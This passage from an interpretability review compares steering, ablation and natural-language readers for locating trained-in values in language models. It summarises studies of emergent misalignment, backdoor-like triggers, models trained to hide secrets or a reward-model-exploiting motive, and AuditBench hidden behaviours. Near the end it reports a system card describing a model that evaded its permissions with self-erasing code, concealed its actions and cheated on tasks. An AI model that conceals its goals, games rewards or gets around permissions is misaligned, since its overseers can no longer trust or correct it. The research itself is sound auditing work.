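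These ablations trace the route of a vector that the researchers added. A model that refuses a harmful request without steering might use other connections, and the circuits can't include anything below the steering layer, where the model's own refusal may begin. Someone could test this by resetting the same 10% of connections while an unsteered model is refusing. If the model still refused, steering would be using a circuit that the model doesn't need for its own refusals. This is a real possibility because Shih and colleagues found steering vectors that worked only when they were many times longer than the natural difference between two prompts.

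### Choosing heads by patching and by knockout

*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of ranking attention heads to see which finds the best places to steer. It starts from components, whereas the circuit study started from a vector and looked for the components involved. The experiments used three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks: making a model refuse, making it less sycophantic, and making it answer in verse.

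Each example is a pair of prompts that differ in one word or so, with the model's full response to each. For refusal, one prompt is harmless and the other harmful. In activation patching, they run the harmless prompt, give one head the output it had on the harmful prompt, and calculate

effect = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

where both probabilities are for the whole written response, after the patch. A high score means that the head's output moves the model towards the entire refusal, which is a better target than a single answer letter. In the knockout version, they set the head's output to zero instead. They also ranked heads by how accurately a linear probe could classify the prompt from them, and at random.

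They then steered the highest-ranked heads with several methods, and a judge model checked whether each response showed the concept and stayed fluent and relevant. The table gives the success rate averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of heads. The middle columns show the three-model average for one method, which adds a mean-difference vector to each selected head.

| How they ranked the heads | Refusal, adding a vector | Sycophancy, adding a vector | All tasks and steering methods |
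|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Linear probe | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Knockout | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

With plain vector addition, the heads chosen by knockout beat random heads in all nine combinations of model and task, and on average did slightly better than those chosen by probes. Knockout's average in the last column is no better than chance because of the other steering methods, which overwrite a head's output or apply a trained edit. The results suggest that knockout found moderately good steering sites and patching found better ones.

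Even this understates what ablation could contribute, because Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ablated heads on the harmless prompt. A head that promotes refusal only when a request is harmful contributes little on that prompt, so setting it to zero changes little. The highest-scoring heads are those whose removal makes refusal more likely, and they may normally support the helpful answer. Finding the heads that refusal depends on would require ablating heads while the model is refusing. The thrift team should likewise ablate heads in the tuned model on questions where it chooses the cheaper option.

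The sycophancy result has a different problem. In each pair of prompts, the user asks for a critique of a haiku, saying in one that they love it and in the other that they hate it. Steering towards the activations from the "hate" prompt made the feedback more critical, and the researchers counted this as less sycophancy. But a sycophantic model would also criticise a poem that the user hates. Steering may have left the model's sycophancy unchanged and altered only its representation of the user's opinion. In that case the heads carry information about the user, which is an input to the value.

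Two other results fit this reading. Steering a random 3% of the heads succeeded completely on this task, so the information is probably spread throughout the network. On a different set of sycophancy prompts, in which experts state an opinion, steering succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time.

Steering every head at once sometimes worked as well as steering the selected few. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that localisation may matter more for finer or combined goals than for broad contrasts like these. The success with all heads also shows that an experimenter can easily steer a model without knowing which components carry the behaviour.

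### Value vectors and value neurons

The ten Schwartz values that Han and colleagues studied are much closer to values in the strict sense. The researchers intervened on both the directions and the neurons that write them, so we can check whether the two interventions have the same effect.

Han and colleagues computed the directions from the model's own answers to 26,334 questions people had asked chatbots. A judge model sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value, and each direction is a mean-difference vector averaged over all tokens of the answers. To separate trained values from instructed ones, they projected each direction out of the other, which split each into a shared part and a unique part.

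Adding the directions changed the values that the models expressed in questionnaires and in dilemmas where two values conflict, and so did turning up the neurons. Directions computed from English answers also worked in other languages, which suggests that they capture more than certain English phrases. The instructed directions steered more strongly than the trained ones. The part found only in the trained direction mainly made the model's wording more varied, which suggests that much of what makes it a value direction lies in the part it shares with the instructed one.

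The agreement between directions and neurons doesn't independently confirm the directions, because Han and colleagues selected neurons whose output vectors point along the value directions. Turning these neurons up pushes the residual stream roughly where the directions would have pushed it. The agreement is still some evidence, because the test could have failed if the neurons were never active or if later layers cancelled what they wrote.

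Their method suggests a way to put steering and ablation on one scale. They multiplied the activation of each selected neuron by a factor β, using β = 7 in Qwen2.5-7B. At β = 1 nothing changes, and β = 0 would be zero ablation. A neuron with an activation of 0.4 would contribute 2.8 times its output vector at β = 7 and nothing at β = 0. A neuron that is inactive on a question contributes nothing at any β, so raising β can only strengthen a process that is already under way, whereas adding a vector can have an effect even when those neurons are inactive.

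The thrift team could run its tuned model at β = 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 7 with the same neurons. If thrift rises steadily across the range, the neurons both produce the value and support it in ordinary use. If thrift increases when β is raised above 1 but doesn't decrease when β is lowered below 1, the neurons can be used to strengthen the value, but the model can also express it by other means.

### Partisan orientation before and after training

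A site's role can also change during training. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Instruct, whose later training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF rewards the answers people prefer.

Tam found the partisan direction by fitting a linear probe to 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of the Instruct model, the probe separated Republicans from Democrats well, scoring 0.935 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. In an earlier study that Tam recounts, removing this direction from the Instruct model often neutralised partisan content, and amplifying it often made the content more extreme. However, some answers kept a partisan lean after ablation, and amplification sometimes moved answers the wrong way.

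Tam gave the base and Instruct models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". The base model took a partisan side in many of its completions, and its activations along the direction ranged from −0.5 to 1.253. The Instruct model laid out several points of view, and its activations ranged only from −0.011 to 0.388. Tam then used a sparse autoencoder to find five features that seem to represent partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These features were occasionally active in the base model but exactly zero in the Instruct model on every prompt.

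Tam steered two of these features in both models. With the anti-Biden feature turned up, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke". The Instruct model described the programmes' aims neutrally, as it had before steering. Tam concludes that RLHF left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output.

One piece of the evidence carries no weight. Steering shifted the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and Tam takes this as a sign that the representation still responds. But if *w* is the partisan direction and *d* the steered feature, then

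(h + αd)·w = h·w + α(d·w)

so the shift is α(d·w) whatever the activation h may be. Any two models would show the same shift at that layer, even if one had no representation of politics at all.

The results suggest that the same push at the same layer has much less influence on the text after RLHF than before. They don't show that RLHF cut the connection for the full partisan direction, since amplifying that direction changed the Instruct model's text in the earlier study. At the highest strength, steering with the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by only 1.46, compared with 12 for steering along the partisan direction itself, so a stronger push along the feature might have had some effect.

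The inactive features are the most instructive for localisation. Ablating them in the Instruct model would change nothing on these 84 prompts, because the features are already at zero. Steering them also did little, so both results would suggest that the features don't matter. But steering the same features does change the base model's text. A team that had only the finished model could correctly report that its answers don't depend on this site, yet miss that steering there affected an earlier version.

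The Instruct model's average score on the direction was 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers were neutral. About two-thirds of that score is a constant that the autoencoder learned from the congressional tweets. Most of the features' net contribution comes from a feature for formal writing with numbered points, which Republicans happened to use more often in the strongest examples. Similarly, a tuned model that scores high on the thrift team's direction might just be writing in the style of the thrifty examples.

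### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrow bad data can produce a broad bad disposition, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to give inaccurate health information may begin to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. The thrifty model, which learned from clothes and cooking and then chose the slow bus, similarly applied what it had learned to a new subject.

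Researchers at OpenAI first looked for the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity changed most after such fine-tuning. They then steered those features and had another model grade the answers. This approach is limited because a feature can change a lot without affecting the behaviour. In the thrifty model, for example, features for fabric and recipes might change most.

In a follow-up, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked features by the estimated effect of ablating them. For an activation a at a middle layer and a feature direction d, they estimate how much less likely a given completion would become if they reset the activation along d to its average over many texts:

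effect ≈ −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here ā is the average activation, and g is the slope of the loss. The loss is higher for less likely completions. If the component along d is 3 for a and 1 for ā, and g·d is −0.5, the estimate is (1 − 3) × (−0.5) = 1. Resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 1, so the feature was making this completion more likely. A feature that is inactive, or active but irrelevant, gets an estimate near zero.

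They applied this to a misaligned model, using 35 prompts that had each led to both a good and a bad completion. For each feature, they subtracted the estimate for the good completion from the estimate for the bad one, and they kept the 100 features with the largest difference. Then they turned each feature down in the misaligned model and up in a separate, well-behaved model. They compared the results with those for the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. More of the features chosen by the estimate changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

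This tests agreement more strictly than the refusal experiment did, because the researchers chose the features from ablation estimates alone and steered them afterwards. It supports agreement between steering and ablation for individual features in one layer. However, the ablation estimates are only linear approximations, and turning a feature down isn't the same as removing it, because a large enough push moves the activation past its normal level.

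The researchers also studied a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The feature with the largest estimated effect was the same as in the first model. Turning it up increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. It tends to activate on heated political arguments and promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming". Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

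This makes it doubtful that the feature is the disposition itself. An inflammatory manner could lead a model to say terrible things about many subjects and also to agree with a user in overheated terms. The feature passes both tests, but it may represent a style that two different bad behaviours share. The thrift team would face a similar doubt if its best feature promoted blunt advice, because blunt advisers may also tell people to save money.

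In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a direction carries over between models by taking a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model and removing it from others fine-tuned on different bad data. This reduced misaligned behaviour in those models too, which is hard to explain if the direction represented only the subject of the first dataset. The direction could still represent a manner common to the datasets, such as recklessness or hostility.

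### The override direction

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied a subtler trained tendency. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one version and conflicted with them in the other. They asked models to summarise both versions. When the claim conflicted with their beliefs, models more often softened, corrected or reversed it without telling the reader. All 22 models they tested did this, and their faithfulness was 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points lower on the conflicting versions.

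Training is at least partly responsible for the gap, which fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points when the researchers changed the preference data to favor faithful summaries of conflicting claims and repeated that stage of training.

In Gemma-3-27B, the difference between activations on the two versions lay almost entirely along one direction at layer 30. Ablating that direction restored faithfulness in 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries in a set of 30 documents on safety topics. Steering along the corresponding direction raised faithfulness from 76% to 93%. Ablation and steering therefore agree on both the direction and the layer, which the refusal result did not establish.

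This agreement is limited, however, because both interventions made the summaries more faithful, so they resemble two ways of weakening the same tendency. Neither tests whether adding the direction makes a model distort a claim that it would otherwise report correctly. The ablation result also rests on only 12 cases, so the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 65%.

Zahraei and colleagues call the direction an "override direction" rather than a "faithfulness direction" because, when they translated it into vocabulary, it separated language that attributes a claim to its source from language that objects or contrasts. A model that values accurate reporting and one that has merely learned when to insert an objection could both respond to these interventions in the same way. A task in which faithful reporting requires an objection, such as summarising a document that rebuts a popular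 belief, could tell them apart. A direction for faithfulness should help the model keep the rebuttal, while a direction against objecting might make the model leave it out.

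## Readers and interventions tried on models with a value trained in

Researchers who train a trait into a model know what a reader should find there. They also have the original model, so they can compare the two models' activations to see what the training changed. After some kinds of fine-tuning, the difference in activations is surprisingly simple.

### Fine-tuning that adds one vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on choices between a risky option and a safe one. The examples always favoured the same kind of option, but no label identified the risky one. They then tested whether the tuned model would correctly describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious.

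They trained a low-rank adapter on the MLP of a single layer, then started again with another layer. Adapters at layers 20 to 30 did about as well as a set of adapters covering all 46 layers, with the best result near layer 22. To see what the layer-22 adapter had learned, they recorded the vector it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these 40 vectors lay along one line, because the cosine between almost any two had an absolute value close to 1. The adapter was doing much the same thing to a naval battle as to a choice about risk. (The comparison ignored the sign of the cosine, so the vector could still change in length, or even reverse, from token to token.)

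A steering vector trained directly, without an adapter, did at least as well on the same test. It was added only at the last token before the answer.

This affects what we can conclude when steering and ablation agree. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector v to every activation at one layer and changes nothing else:

h_tuned = h_original + v

Adding v to the original model recreates the tuned model, and subtracting v from the tuned model recovers the original. In the thrift example, steering would raise the score from 9 to 17 and ablation would lower it from 17 to 9. These results agree perfectly because they are the same comparison made in both directions. They confirm that training added v, but not whether v stands for thrift or for something broader, such as caution.

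Each adapter in the layer sweep came from a separate training run, so the sweep shows only where training can install a preference about risk. A model with adapters at every layer might carry the same preference somewhere else.

Wang and colleagues then read the vectors with the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word and lists the words with the highest scores. For the cautious model at layer 22, the top ten included words for lowering or reducing in several languages, "cautious", "cautions" and the unrelated "clarinet". For layers 20 to 29, they judged by eye how many of the top ten words related to risk or safety. The share fell in later layers roughly as the adapters' performance did. Reading the vectors and training the adapters therefore gave similar results about depth, although the researchers knew which words they hoped to see.

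On other tasks the vectors worked but were not readable. In one, the model had to identify an unnamed function from its inputs and outputs. The vector from the adapter helped the original model describe the function, though less reliably than the adapter did. The vector's top words made no sense. Vectors trained for this task from different random starting points had low cosine similarity to each other.

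A constant vector can produce a conditional preference. In another experiment, the model learned to choose the risky option only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One vector, added at the last token of every prompt, reproduced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, although the information that decided the choice was at the trigger. Preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changed which earlier tokens the model attended to at the last token. When the researchers restored the original model's attention queries (the vectors that determine which tokens the model attends to) at the last token in every layer, the trigger no longer affected the choice.

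### Reading and steering with the same difference

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for similar vectors in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the models had been trained on false facts, such as bad instructions for baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, and six had been trained to hide a secret word. The last was a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

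They ran each tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations, separately for each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

They read δ with Patchscope, the early reader that copies a vector into another prompt. Their prompt repeated words in an arrow pattern and ended with a question mark. They inserted δ at the question mark and recorded the model's guesses for the next word. They also steered the tuned model by adding δ at every token, using the highest strength that kept the text coherent.

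For the cat-loving model, the top guess, with a probability of 0.953, was an arrow, probably copied from the prompt's pattern. "Cat" came fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the guesses included "stocks" and "investments", and the steered model's joke was a pitch for high-growth shares. Across the models, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, counting only the best token position.

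An agent built on GPT-5 received the words and the steered replies, and tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. A judge model graded its answers from 1 to 5. When the agent could ask the models up to five questions, it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them and scored 4 or 5 for 30%. An agent that saw only ordinary replies identified at least the broad subject for 39% and scored 4 or 5 for 1%, even with 50 questions.

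The readings and the steered replies point to the same subjects, but they are not independent evidence, because both come from δ. If the average contains something irrelevant, both will show it. Patchscope is also close to a steering experiment, since it puts a vector into a running model and records the output.

Suppose the thrifty model's difference vector is

δ = 0.9c + 0.3t

where c is a direction for clothes and cooking, t is a direction for thrift, and the two are perpendicular. Then 90% of the squared length of δ belongs to clothes and cooking. Patchscope might return "cotton" and "recipe", and steering might fill a joke with aprons. The methods would agree, and neither would have found thrift. A more independent test would steer with the vector from thrifty and costly answers, which the team computed without the original model, and have a trained reader describe the tuned model's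 whole activation.

### Removing the difference

For some of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues also removed the vector by resetting the tuned model's activation along δ to its value in the original model at every token.

When the researchers reset the vector, all three small models they tested became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning documents. The effect was much larger than when they reset directions built from the differences between pairs of random activations. This is a stricter control than random directions because a model's computation is likely to use such differences. On unrelated text, two of the three models became better at prediction. The vector seems to constantly bias the model toward its training subject, which improves prediction on the fine-tuning documents and slightly worsens it elsewhere. The researchers regard this as a form of overfitting.

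This study comes closest to using steering, ablation and a natural-language reader (Patchscope) on one trained-in trait. But the trait was a false fact, the experiments used a single layer, and the ablation score measured how well the model predicted documents, not whether it still asserted the fact. No published study seems to apply all three methods to one trained value over the same set of layers, although a small or very recent one could easily have gone unnoticed.

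The researchers also warn that narrow fine-tuning makes model organisms unrealistically easy to read. When they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the traces shrank, even at one ordinary passage for every ten about the false fact. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. Weaker learning may explain part of this drop, because some of the models also absorbed the false facts less well, one of them much less. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no detectable traces.

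This warning applies to the thrifty model, since all of its training exchanges concern clothes and cooking. The team could mix in ordinary conversations and check that the score stays near 17. It could also subtract the activations of the control model, which was trained on the same subjects without the preference, so that clothes and cooking mostly cancel out of δ.

### Activation oracles on fine-tuned models

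Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the models before this fine-tuning. In 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each of which hinted at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability tool. On versions of Llama-3.3-70B that followed hidden, encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best existing tool 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, clever prompting worked better than the oracle.

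Another test used something closer to a value than a secret word. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B separately on risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, and bad medical advice, which gave them six models. They then ran Minder and colleagues' test with the oracle in place of Patchscope and steering. The oracle received the same kind of difference vectors and a fixed request to describe what was happening in the text.

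Both approaches averaged about 2 out of 5. For these models, a 2 means that the agent identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance, and a higher score requires noticing that something is wrong with the model. A higher score may have been impossible, because half of the training data was ordinary chat and only one of the six models still behaved badly outside its subject. A 2 shows that the tool can recover a topic, as an oracle would if it answered "shopping for clothes" about the thrifty model.

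The oracle was much easier to use. Minder and colleagues' method needed about 100 trial responses to find the right steering strength for each model, while the oracle used one question for all of them. But the oracle's success doesn't independently confirm the Patchscope readings, because both started from the same differences.

These tests also provide little evidence about depth, because the team took all the activations for the main tests from halfway up the network. They do provide a hint about tokens, because reading a single token could work better for the secret words than feeding the oracle every token of the prompt, as the main tests did. This fits Bazzani and Mossing's finding that such secrets were concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn.

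### An audit of a hidden motive

The most ambitious test of a reader on a trained-in trait used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a concealed motive. The model was first trained on documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share. (A reward model scores a language model's answers during training.) Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases while hiding that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

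Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could talk to the model and, in some runs, use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder trained only on general text. To win, it had to discover that the model's odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

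That is a clear improvement, but even with the NLA, the agent didn't find the answer in at least 85% of runs. Nor did the NLA help it find many more of the individual habits. The NLA mainly helped by connecting habits such as the chocolate with the idea of reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for that idea. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

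The result depended on the layer the NLA was trained on. Output from an NLA trained just below the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias even when the user made an ordinary request, such as asking for an omelette recipe, and sometimes named the fictional Oxford study. These mentions were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Output from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up didn't mention reward models, but often described particular biases of the model. Earlier work with sparse autoencoders had also found features for reward-model bias near the middle but not in later layers.

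A motive and the habits it produces may therefore be easiest to read at different layers. If thrift behaved the same way, a reader might find "wants to save money" at layer 12 but only "recommends the slow bus" at layer 28. However, mentions of reward models rose and fell during the NLA's own training, with an unexplained peak about halfway through, so the contrast between layers could have been different if training had stopped at another point.

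The NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. It could have mentioned the study because an activation encoded the idea, or because a vaguer signal triggered knowledge already in the NLA's weights. The difference between layers is evidence against the second explanation if the later NLAs started from the same copy. A more direct check would be to give the NLA activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same prompts and count how often it still mentioned reward models.

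The result could still be useful to an auditor under either explanation, because an auditor wants to know what the model has learned and may not care which activation holds it. But the difference between the explanations is crucial for localisation. The audit also didn't include steering or ablation of the motive at either depth, so we don't know whether the chocolate behaviour depends on what the NLA found near the middle.

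### Steering with an edited description

An NLA makes an unusual kind of steering possible, because its reconstructor can turn any description into a vector. A researcher takes the verbaliser's description of an activation h, changes a few words, and runs the reconstructor on both versions. The difference between the two outputs becomes the steering vector:

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

The researcher then adds Δ at a chosen strength, as in ordinary steering. Any reconstruction error common to both descriptions cancels in Δ.

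Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA on Claude Opus 4.6 while the model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the description to mention a mouse, a house and some cheese, then steered at the line break with a vector built from the edited text. At high enough strengths, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. However, a vector built from text about mice might make the model say "mouse" whatever it had been planning.

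Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt contained a small formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The team edited descriptions of a single token in the formula to mention a penalty instead of a reward, then steered the model at that token with the resulting vector. The model gave odd numbers far more often than with a random vector, and always answered with a number. The edit hadn't swapped "even" for "odd", so the vector probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

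In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used edited descriptions to change Qwen3-1.7B's tendency to stop and doubt its own work while reasoning. The NLA read layer 20 of 28 at the breaks between paragraphs, where its descriptions often predicted what would come next. One edit replaced the prediction with a sentence about double-checking, and another with a sentence about carrying on. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt after a single, fairly weak push.

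| What was added at the break | Where the model had gone on normally | Where the model had written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit that predicts carrying on | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit shifted the model's behaviour in the direction its words suggested. Vitenko then averaged the "carrying on" edits from 35 breaks in one solution and added the resulting vector throughout the model's reasoning on new problems. On a test of 1,319 school maths questions, the model wrote 45.8% less and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On an easier subset of these questions, the edited-description vector shortened its output by 42.9%, compared with 26.8% for a mean-difference vector that Vitenko had tuned separately.

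These results show that the reconstructor can produce good steering vectors. They are weaker evidence that the verbaliser's descriptions are true, because the reconstructor would also produce a vector from a made-up description. Vitenko acknowledges not testing descriptions written by hand without using the activation. If those steered equally well, the verbaliser's reading of the activation would have contributed nothing to the success.

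The thrift team could run this comparison at layer 20. It would take a description of the tuned model, change "favours the cheaper option" to "favours the dearer option", and steer with the difference between the two reconstructed activations. Then it would do the same with a description written by someone who had never seen the activation. A larger drop in thrift from the first description would support the reading, while equal drops would show only that the reconstructor encodes the meaning of "cheaper".

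Edited descriptions might also help show how deep in a model a value sits. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the "mouse" description, Opus 4.6 behaved as before. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The difference might be due to the layer or the model. The team didn't try this technique on the reward-seeking version of Haiku, although changing "reward models like chocolate" to "reward models dislike chocolate" would have been a natural way to test whether its motive affected its behavior.

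### The same trait from different training

If how a trait is trained in determines how easy it is to find, a result from one model organism may reflect the training method more than the tool. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using 61 versions of two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each version had one of three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. The preference for Italian food is the closest to a value.

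They trained each trait in seven ways. Six start from a finished model and use example conversations, invented documents about the trait, or pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without unrelated data. In the seventh, called "integrated", they altered part of the preference data in OLMo's own later training, so that the model acquired the trait along with everything else it learned at that stage.

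They adjusted the training so that all versions showed a given trait about equally often. With few exceptions, each version's rate was within six percentage points of the integrated version's. Differences in how easy the trait was to find were therefore unlikely to come from how often the model showed it.

They then used activation oracles, steering and two word-listing methods, including the logit lens. For the oracle and steering tests, another language model guessed the trait from the output without knowing what to look for. The steering score is therefore also a kind of reading, because it measures whether that model can identify the trait from steered text, not how much steering strengthens the trait.

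Results varied widely within each trait, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one trait to another. Only one pattern was fairly consistent. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for both oracles and steering with nearly every trait and model. Traits that a model had learned from another model's answers, a process called distillation, were also hard to find:

| How the model acquired the trait | Average oracle accuracy |
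|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

An oracle could succeed on one model and fail on another that favours Italian food just as reliably. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that some training data has an unnatural style that makes a trait stand out, and that a distilled model doesn't pick up this style because it learns only from another model's ordinary answers.

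In these tests, the oracles and steering both used the difference between the tuned model and its original, so their low scores on the integrated models are not independent evidence that there is little to find. A training method that leaves a smaller or messier difference will lower both scores, whatever the rest of the activation contains. When the oracles were given whole activations from the Italian-food models instead, their accuracy was roughly the same for every training method.

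Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide the traits. In eight comparisons on OLMo with equal amounts of both kinds of data, oracle accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' findings. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the trait equally strong, while mixing also weakened some of the false facts in the earlier study. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the facts weakened much less than the traces did in two of Minder and colleagues' three models.

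Submarine models trained on newly generated data were generally harder to read than those trained on existing data, although both mentioned submarines equally often. Shuffling the training data changed very little for the cake-baking trait, the only one the team checked, so these differences aren't just noise between training runs.

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and each reported score is the best of two or three layers, so we can't tell from the study whether training methods place a trait at different depths. The study is still a good reason for the thrift team not to rely on a single model. The team could train thrift in three or four ways, so that each model scores about 17 out of 20, and fill in the grid for each. If layer 20 stood out in only one model, that would be a result of how that model was trained.

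In larger models too, how easily a hidden behaviour can be found depends on how it was trained in. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or opposition to AI regulation. Their auditing agent found behaviours more easily in models trained on invented documents than in those trained on demonstrations, and less easily in models better trained not to confess. They didn't match how strongly the models showed each behaviour, so differences in strength may explain some of this variation.

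In these audits, the agent could steer the model towards honesty and see whether it would admit to the hidden behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, in two groups of *AuditBench* models based on Llama-3.3-70B, agents found the behaviour about 42% to 44% of the time without steering, 35% to 39% with the original honesty vector, and 83% to 91% with a new vector applied in a new way. A good steering vector can evidently make a model reveal a trait, but the vector acts on honesty, so we can't infer anything about where the trait is from the layer where the vector is applied.

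### Separate tools for separate episodes

Developers of commercial models can't check a reading against a trait they planted, which makes it more important that they use several tools on the same behaviour. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, argues that Anthropic didn't do this where it mattered most in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the long safety report that accompanied the model. The card uses emotion vectors (directions for 171 human emotions, computed from stories about them), sparse-autoencoder features, and verbalisers that put activations into words. Peiris lists which results it reports for each kind of misbehaviour:

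| Episodes | Emotion vectors | Sparse-autoencoder features | Verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions during tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate concealment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated failure, then cheating on the task | Yes | No | No |

In one concealment episode, the model got around its permissions with code that erased itself. In the cheating episodes, the activation of a "desperation" vector rose while the model was stuck and fell once it found a shortcut. This could mean that something like desperation drives the cheating. Peiris proposes instead that the model represents its situation, such as having few options left or being watched, and that the emotion vectors pick up only the part of that representation that people usually describe in emotional terms.

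Some of the card's other results don't fit the emotional explanation well. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards negative ones made the model stop and think. A vector for perfectionism, which isn't an emotion, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris argues that both could put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. That is plausible, but different emotions could also have different effects, and "situation" is broad enough to explain almost any result.

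The proposed test is simple because the episodes and the tools already exist. Anthropic would apply the emotion vectors to the concealment episodes. If the vectors' readings stayed flat while the features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were strongly active, something relevant to the behaviour would lie outside the space of the emotion vectors. The test particularly suits one episode, in which the verbaliser's output mentioned "escalating excitement" while the model was building its exploit but became purely strategic once the model began to hide what it had done. The emotion vectors should show whether the excitement really faded.

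Peiris also proposes running the sparse autoencoder on the cheating episodes. If features for cheating became active before the desperation vector rose, or at the same time, desperation would look more like a by-product than a cause. Anthropic could also compare the directions of the features and emotion vectors without running the model again. The card reports that a feature for unsafe code has a cosine of about 0.13 with its nearest emotion vectors, but Peiris found no such figure for the concealment features. That cosine is well above chance, but any one of those emotion vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

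Joint readings would show which representations are active together and in what order, but a feature that becomes active early could still have no effect on the outcome. To find out whether the concealment features matter, Anthropic would have to ablate them during the episode and see whether the model still erased its code.

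## Direct comparisons of where a concept is read and where it is steered

A few studies read and steered a concept at the same sites. Nearly all of them read it with linear probes or the logit lens, and the concepts were mostly truthfulness, sentiment and emotion rather than trained values, so the results apply to natural-language readers only by analogy. A reader, like a probe, is trained to recover information from an activation whether or not the model uses it, so if a probe can read a concept where steering has no effect, a reader might too. But a reader can combine parts of an activation in more complicated ways than a linear probe, which computes a single weighted sum, so a probe's failure at some layer is weak evidence that a reader would fail there.

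### Why the best probe can steer badly

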